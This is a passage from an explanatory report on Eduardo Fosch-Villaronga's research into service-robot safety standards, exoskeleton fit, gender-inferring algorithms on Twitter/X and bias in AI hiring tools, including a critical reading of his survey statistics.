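The trial would also cost far more than a push test, which needs a laboratory, volunteers and perhaps a few weeks. To test a standard, companies must develop products under rules that may still change. Large manufacturers can afford this more easily than start-ups, so the evidence might come mainly from the companies that already have the most influence over standards. Public funding for small companies could reduce this problem, but it would make the trial more expensive.

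In *Science for Robot Policy*, Fosch-Villaronga, Shaffique and colleagues (2025) describe experiments as part of a five-step process. Researchers first identify risks and decide which matter most. They then run experiments in a simulator, a testing zone, a living lab or the real market. Next, they turn the results into information relevant to policy, and then refine that into knowledge policymakers can use. Finally, policymakers use that knowledge to revise the rules.

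In the exoskeleton case, the sensor readings would be the raw results. A finding that wearers recover less well from sideways pushes would be relevant information, and a paper comparing possible limits and their costs would be knowledge a committee could act on. The model relies on "knowledge brokers", who translate between researchers and policymakers. LIAISON's experience suggests that this work is necessary, since its researchers had to collect developers' complaints themselves.

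However, brokers must be paid, and someone has to maintain the data after a research grant ends. The five steps also have not been tested as a procedure. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, who designed the model, say only that its benefits could follow "if successful".

### From the testing zone to the home

Even a well-run experiment may not predict what happens in someone's home. In a testbed, the floor is clear, a technician is watching and the volunteer knows that a push is coming. At home, the same person may be tired, trip over a rug and have nobody nearby. A harness also makes people less afraid of falling, which is a problem if the researchers are studying that fear.

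In Raconteur's *what happens when your robots go haywire*, a spokesperson for the British Standards Institute says that data used to configure safe robots come from experiments on fit, healthy people of working age, and asks whether such data are valid for robots in public places. The same doubt applies to personal care robots, whose users are often old or ill.

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), researchers developed safety tests for robots in a public library and a park. They found few, if any, standards that applied to public spaces, and chose the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 as one of their core safety standards for the library. For the park, they covered nearly all the test objects in denim, which is common in public places, or in a cloth that reflects less light. They also investigated the robot's depth camera, although only its bumper had a safety function. They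 dropped tests of electrical safety in the library because these were not feasible during the event.

Robots could be tested in simulators, then in testing zones, living labs and real markets, with each stage more realistic and harder to control than the one before. A regulator could approve an exoskeleton after testbed trials and require its maker to report falls from the first hundred homes. Monitoring at home would also help detect the delayed injuries that Martinetti and colleagues describe, which a two-week experiment would almost certainly miss. Robots that keep learning after their sale pose a harder problem. Fosch Villaronga and Golia warned in 2019 that they could undermine testing zones, because the robot in the home would differ from the one that passed the test.

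### How far SAFE and SOUND has come

Fosch-Villaronga is trying to carry out this programme through SAFE and SOUND, a project that the European Research Council is funding with 1.5 million euros from 2023 to 2028. According to CORDIS's *Evidence-based policies for safe healthcare robots*, the team plans to identify gaps in the rules, investigate them in testing zones, and use the data to propose policy changes, design requirements and a charter of users' rights.

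The first part is well advanced. CORDIS's *Towards Evidence-based Policies for Safe and Sound Robots*, the project's own report for June 2023 to November 2025, reports that the team had refined the definitions of mobile servant and physical assistant robots, mapped gaps in the rules, and ranked those gaps with help from developers, policymakers and users. But halfway through the project, the team was still "laying the foundations" for its robot experiments.

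The project's publications listed on CORDIS in May 2026 include reviews of definitions, legal analyses and a study in which people drew the exoskeletons they would like. None of the listed titles mentions a robot test. The report calls Science for Robot Policy a "breakthrough in regulatory thinking", but it also lists demonstrating the model in real-world experiments among the remaining needs, which better describes the model's status.

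### The new ISO 13482 and EU law

ISO has almost finished revising the standard. Work began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. Voting on a draft ran from August to November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025. In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* still listed the final draft as awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition remained current.

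The new edition will cover service robots for personal and commercial use, but still exclude medical and industrial robots. BSI, the British standards body, attributes the revision partly to the growth of service robot markets since 2014. The wider scope contradicts the 2023 review's advice to write a standard for each category, but the 2024 draft gives wearable robots their own chapter, which partly serves the same purpose.

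That chapter includes sections on instability after a collision, assistance that pushes a joint beyond its range, and movements out of step with the wearer's. Other sections of the draft cover mental stress, cybersecurity and data privacy. These headings match several of Fosch-Villaronga's complaints, and instability after a collision is one of PROPELLING's three cases. PROPELLING may have influenced that section, but exoskeleton makers also know the hazard and could have raised it themselves.

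The draft also has one annex linking it to the EU's Machinery Directive and another to the Machinery Regulation, which is due to replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. Makers who follow the new standard will be presumed to meet the Regulation only after the European Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk AI. This category includes AI used as a safety component in certain products that an outside body must assess, which can include robots. The Act originally set August 2027 as the start date for these rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, they do not yet apply in December 2026.

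Fosch-Villaronga and his team are now members of the working group responsible for ISO 13482, the standard he has criticized for a decade. Membership gives him the direct channel to rule-makers that LIAISON lacked, and he can use it to press ISO to consider neglected users. It also means that he will no longer be a fully independent judge of the standard the group produces.

His robot tests will probably come too late to influence this edition, because ISO members vote on a final draft without changing its technical content. If ISO publishes the standard in early 2027, the next regular review will be due around 2032, about four years after SAFE and SOUND ends.

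## Gender and diversity bias in AI and robots, 2020 to 2026

ISO 13482 neglects users including women, children and older people, and Fosch-Villaronga has found similar neglect in software. Since 2020 he has studied programs that guess whether a person is male or female. He led a pilot project on them with the Leiden computer scientist Tessa Verhoef, according to *Gendering Algorithms*, a page from his research group, LAIDEN.

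### How software infers a gender

A gender classification system is software that infers a person's gender from text, images or behaviour. Social media companies use it to choose posts and advertisements for their users. *A little bird told me your gender* (Fosch-Villaronga, Poulsen and colleagues, 2021) describes how these systems work. Developers collect examples, such as posts or photographs, and label each one male or female. A program extracts features from the examples, such as the frequency of certain words or the shape of a face, and learns which features go with which label. For a new user, it extracts the same features and assigns the label that fits them better.

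One such system learned from posts on an online bulletin board about AIDS. Women there used words such as "thank", "bless" and "illness" about twice as often as men, while men used "accurate" and "issue" about twice as often as women. A simple classifier that starts from even odds would double the odds of "female" at each word from the first group and halve them at each word from the second. A man who used three words from the first group to write about a sick friend would therefore be classified as female, with odds of eight to one, or a probability of 89%.

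Such guesses are often good enough to sell advertising. Three classifiers that used tweets were right between 62% and 68% of the time, and another reached 80%. Researchers predicted gender with 93% accuracy from about 250 of a person's Facebook likes, but with only about 60% accuracy from a single like.

The system relies largely on stereotypes, so it does worst on people who write, dress or look unlike most of the men or women in its training data. It is always wrong about non-binary people because it has no label for them. Systems that classify faces have similar problems. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites tests from 2018 in which commercial systems misclassified up to 34.7% of dark-skinned women but only 0.8% of white-skinned men. Those figures are old and are weak evidence about software that reads tweets, but they show that error rates can differ widely between groups even when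 average accuracy is high.

Fosch-Villaronga, Mut-Piña and colleagues (2025), in *User perceptions of misgendering algorithms*, separate four dimensions that a two-way label runs together:

- **Sex** means the physical characteristics a person is born with.
- **Attraction**, or sexual orientation, concerns whom a person is drawn to.
- **Expression** is how a person presents gender through clothing and behaviour.
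- **Identity** is a person's own sense of their gender.

Developers usually take sex as their reference point, but the tweets a classifier analyses mostly provide evidence of gender expression, and users judge the result by their gender identity. For many people all three match, so the label is right. For others, the system can misgender them (assign them a gender that is not their own) even when it works exactly as its developers intended.

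### The Twitter pilot

Twitter, now called X, inferred the gender of users who had not stated one. For four days in May 2020, Fosch-Villaronga and three colleagues ran a survey on Twitter to find out how often those inferences were wrong. The 109 respondents looked up the gender listed in their account settings and reported whether it was correct. The team expected Twitter to misgender gay men more often than straight men because of the long history of portraying gay men as feminine.

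Twitter had the wrong gender for 21 respondents, or 19%. They included two of the 25 straight men (8%), six of the 37 straight women (16%) and six of the 24 gay men (25%). Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues also report that Twitter misgendered all the non-binary respondents, although their table shows errors for only three of the four.

The researchers' claim that their hypothesis was confirmed is too strong. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between gay and straight men about one time in seven, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples. The researchers also recruited through their own Twitter networks, where people with a wrong label may have been more eager to answer. And 61% of respondents did not know whether they had ever told Twitter their gender, so some of the labels treated as Twitter's guesses may have come from the users themselves. The team acknowledged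 that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and planned a larger survey.

### The larger survey

In November 2023 the team surveyed X users through Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. The article reports 1,523 respondents in its abstract but 1,553 in its methods section. To measure misgendering, the researchers used only the roughly 720 people who did not report having stated a gender when they signed up.

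| Group | Wrong gender | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 47 | 367 | 13% |
| Men | 25 | 355 | 7% |
| Straight | 24 | 457 | 5% |
| Not straight | 48 | 265 | 18% |
| Cisgender | 38 | 637 | 6% |
| Not cisgender | 34 | 86 | 40% |

The article reports 52 errors for cisgender people, those whose gender identity matches the sex recorded at birth, but only 38 fits the total and percentage given. Some other counts do not add up either. For example, the article lists 269 LGBTQ+ respondents but divides them into 240 with the right label and 50 with the wrong one. With the cisgender figure corrected, however, every breakdown of the sample gives 72 errors, so an overall error rate of about 10% looks sound.

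The difference between women and men is the least certain. When the team left out people who identified as neither, the rates fell to 8% and 4%. The team also applied two corrections for the chance that one of several comparisons would look significant by accident. The difference between women and men remained significant only after the less strict correction, while the differences by orientation and cisgender status remained significant after both.

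Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues then used logistic regression, which estimates how a trait changes the odds of a correct label while holding factors such as age and continent constant. The coefficient for people who were not cisgender was -2.27, which means their odds of a correct label were about a tenth (*e*^-2.27 ≈ 0.10) of those of comparable cisgender users. X labeled 599 cisgender respondents correctly and 38 incorrectly, or odds of roughly 16 to 1. A tenth of that is 1.6 to 1, or about 62% correct, close to the 60% in the survey.

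Being gay, bisexual or otherwise not straight also lowered the odds, to a little over a quarter. But once the model included gender expression, orientation no longer had a statistically significant effect. The team suggests that orientation may affect the label through gender expression, which is plausible, since X can observe how people post but not whom they are attracted to. X may therefore mislabel a man who posts unlike most straight men, whether he is gay or straight.

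The regression cannot settle this because it measures "gender expression" by whether someone is cisgender, a term that normally describes identity. This measure therefore merges two of the four dimensions the team had separated.

### Why the second rate was lower

The overall rate of 10% is about half the pilot's. The pilot's larger share of LGBTQ+ respondents explains very little of the difference. Only 62 of its 109 participants were straight, but with the same proportion of straight respondents as the later comparison, its rate would still have been about 18%. X did better in 2023 with both straight and other users.

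How the team found its respondents probably matters more. People who saw a tweet about misgendering may have answered because they already suspected a mistake, whereas Prolific's members answer surveys on many subjects. X may also have changed its system in the meantime.

Both surveys rely on what users reported, and neither gives a rate for X as a whole. In the second, 61% of respondents lived in Europe and 28% in Africa, and the average age was 31. Some respondents may also have forgotten that they had stated a gender, as many in the pilot had. The team has published more than one article on each survey, so these articles should not count as independent confirmations. *Gendering algorithms in social media* also covers the pilot, and a companion article from 2026, *Misgendering algorithms*, covers how common the errors were in the 2023 data.

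### What users objected to

The second survey also asked whether Twitter should assume a user's gender. Excluding neutral answers, 74% disagreed. Another question asked how people felt about being unable to remove the gender from their account. Misgendered users had 68% lower odds of giving a more favourable answer than correctly labelled users. For example, if one correctly labelled user felt positive for every four who felt negative, the ratio among misgendered users would be about one to twelve.

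That difference is large, but the wrong label may not explain all of it. The model accounted for sex and orientation but not gender identity or expression. People who were not cisgender made up almost half of the misgendered group, and transgender and non-binary users might object to a permanent label even when it was correct.

The answers to the second question were also hard to score. Three researchers converted the free-text answers to a seven-point scale without calculating how often they agreed. They scored "Not a big deal to me" as neutral and "Fine" as slightly positive, then left the neutral answers out of this analysis. Two of the article's tables give different numbers for how many people answered this question in the strongest terms.

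In their comments, many respondents were surprised that X assigned a gender at all, and others considered it an invasion of privacy. One respondent whom X had labelled male wondered whether this was because they posted mainly about research and politics. To see their label on a computer, users had to go through several menus and enter a password. The team found no way to see it in the mobile app.

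### Correcting a guess under the GDPR

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include sexual orientation but not gender, even though most legal systems prohibit gender discrimination. A platform therefore faces fewer restrictions on inferring a user's gender than on inferring their sexual orientation.

People also have rights to see their personal data and correct mistakes, but Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues note that it is unclear whether inferred data count as personal data. Even if they do, a user has to know that the label exists before challenging it. Someone who kept their gender from X for privacy can correct a wrong guess only by revealing their gender, and a non-binary user may not find a correct option to choose.

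At the time of the team's pilot, Twitter relied on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that allows a company to process data without consent if the processing is necessary and does not override people's rights. Twitter said that inferring gender, age and interests helped it tailor content, keep the platform safe and enjoyable, and offer targeted advertising. Advertisers can tolerate many errors, so a wrong guess does the platform little harm.

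In reply, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues questioned whether Twitter needed to infer gender for these purposes. They also objected that users could avoid this only by switching off personalisation. They proposed that Twitter ask users their gender and not infer it without consent if they decline to answer.

That would be a better default, but it would not end gender bias. A system without a gender label can still use the same likes and words to show a job advertisement mostly to men. The 2021 article acknowledges that removing gender data does not prevent this indirect discrimination. A complete ban on collecting the data could also make it harder to detect, because an auditor would need to know the gender of at least some users.

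The team's view of better classifiers has also shifted. In 2021 they wanted systems to account for diversity, but also argued that nobody can recognise gender objectively from outside. These positions are hard to reconcile, because a classifier with more categories would still be guessing. By 2025 they were asking policymakers to consider opt-outs, explicit consent, and bans in some contexts. They argued that transparency alone does little for people a binary label cannot describe. *Fairness through Feedback* similarly criticises technical fixes for neglecting the user's own relationship with the system.

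The AI Act offers little help here because its requirement that a system be understandable covers high-risk AI and serves the organisations that deploy it, not ordinary users of X. The team also doubts that X will change voluntarily, but hopes the evidence will influence other platforms.

### Exoskeletons that do not fit

A wrong assumption about the user of a machine worn on the body can cause physical injury. In *Exoskeletons for all*, Søraa and Fosch-Villaronga (2020) investigated who could wear the exoskeletons then on sale. Most manufacturers published no technical details, and most did not reply to enquiries, so the researchers compared the limits of three products.

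Wearers had to be at least 150 centimetres tall for HAL, 152 for Ekso and 155 for Indego. The average height in Indonesia is about 157 centimetres, so many people there would be too short. The weight limit was 100 kilograms for HAL and Ekso and 113 for Indego. The average American man weighs 91 kilograms, so some would be too heavy. Søraa and Fosch-Villaronga thought that only HAL, which accepted wearers up to two metres tall, would suit many Dutch men.

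The same minimum heights affect children most. A later article that Fosch-Villaronga co-wrote compares these limits with the average height of European five-year-olds, which is between 108 and 113 centimetres. Some of the excluded children have movement disorders such as cerebral palsy. Exceptions include a Swiss company that sells child-sized leg braces for its treadmill robot.

The comparison shows that some people cannot use these machines, but it does not show that the machines injure anyone. It also relies on national averages, which describe whole populations rather than the people who need an exoskeleton. A weight limit can protect people, because a frame built for 100 kilograms might fail under someone heavier. To accommodate heavier people, manufacturers would have to redesign the machine, not just raise the limit. Søraa and Fosch-Villaronga accept that a single design makes commercial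 sense, but urge designers to think beyond their target market.

An exoskeleton can fit a woman badly even if she is within its height and weight limits. The European Commission (2023) describes exoskeletons that adjust to different body sizes but do not fit women's hips and breasts. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch addressed this problem in a 2023 paper on ISO 13482. According to Leiden University's *Accounting for diversity in robot design, testbeds, and safety standardisation* (2023), robots designed without regard to differences between bodies may underperform and endanger the people their designers overlooked.

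The paper won its two authors the gold EU Product Safety Award for early-career researchers in 2023. The award carried no money. The jury praised the work as a "prime example" of research that supports gender inclusiveness in standards, which shows that the Commission found the argument useful for policy. Tests like those in PROPELLING could show how dangerous a poor fit is, if the volunteers' bodies varied enough.

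In *My Body, My Exoskeleton* (2025), Seaborn, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues had laypeople draw exoskeletons and then interviewed them. The participants raised some concerns about different body types, but the researchers also noted a lack of concern. Asking users what they want is useful, but designers who relied on it alone could miss problems of fit that measurements would reveal.

The research on exoskeletons draws on intersectionality, the theory that disadvantages such as racism and sexism can combine and reinforce each other. Søraa and Fosch-Villaronga cite the scholar Jennifer Nash, who criticizes the theory for its vague definition, its lack of a clear method, its use of Black women as the standard example, and its uncertain empirical validity. They call all four criticisms valid but do not try to resolve them. The lack of a clear method weakens their own comparison, which mostly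 treats height and weight separately. An intersectional analysis would examine, for example, whether a short, heavy woman recovering from a stroke could wear any of the three exoskeletons.

### Bias in hiring

A biased recruitment system can keep someone from getting a job. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues describe a hiring program at Amazon, which had traditionally employed few women. The program marked applicants down for being president of a "women's chess club" but favoured members of an ordinary chess club. It did not need the applicant's gender as a separate input, because the CV contained a clue to it.

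Fosch-Villaronga led Leiden's part of BIAS, a project on diversity bias in AI for the labour market, which the EU's Horizon Europe programme funded from 2022 to 2026. Leiden University's page on him lists publications including a report on a survey and expert interviews, legal analyses of AI in hiring, and a review of ways to detect bias in language models for languages other than English.

The work on other languages matters because gender clues differ between languages. In Japanese, for instance, men and women may use different words for "I", so an applicant's writing could suggest a gender without mentioning any club. A check that looked only for words such as "women's" would miss this.

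The Dutch Research Council is funding Fosch-Villaronga's next project, Sex, Care and Robots, from 2026 to 2031. The project concerns sexual rights and the use of robots for intimacy.
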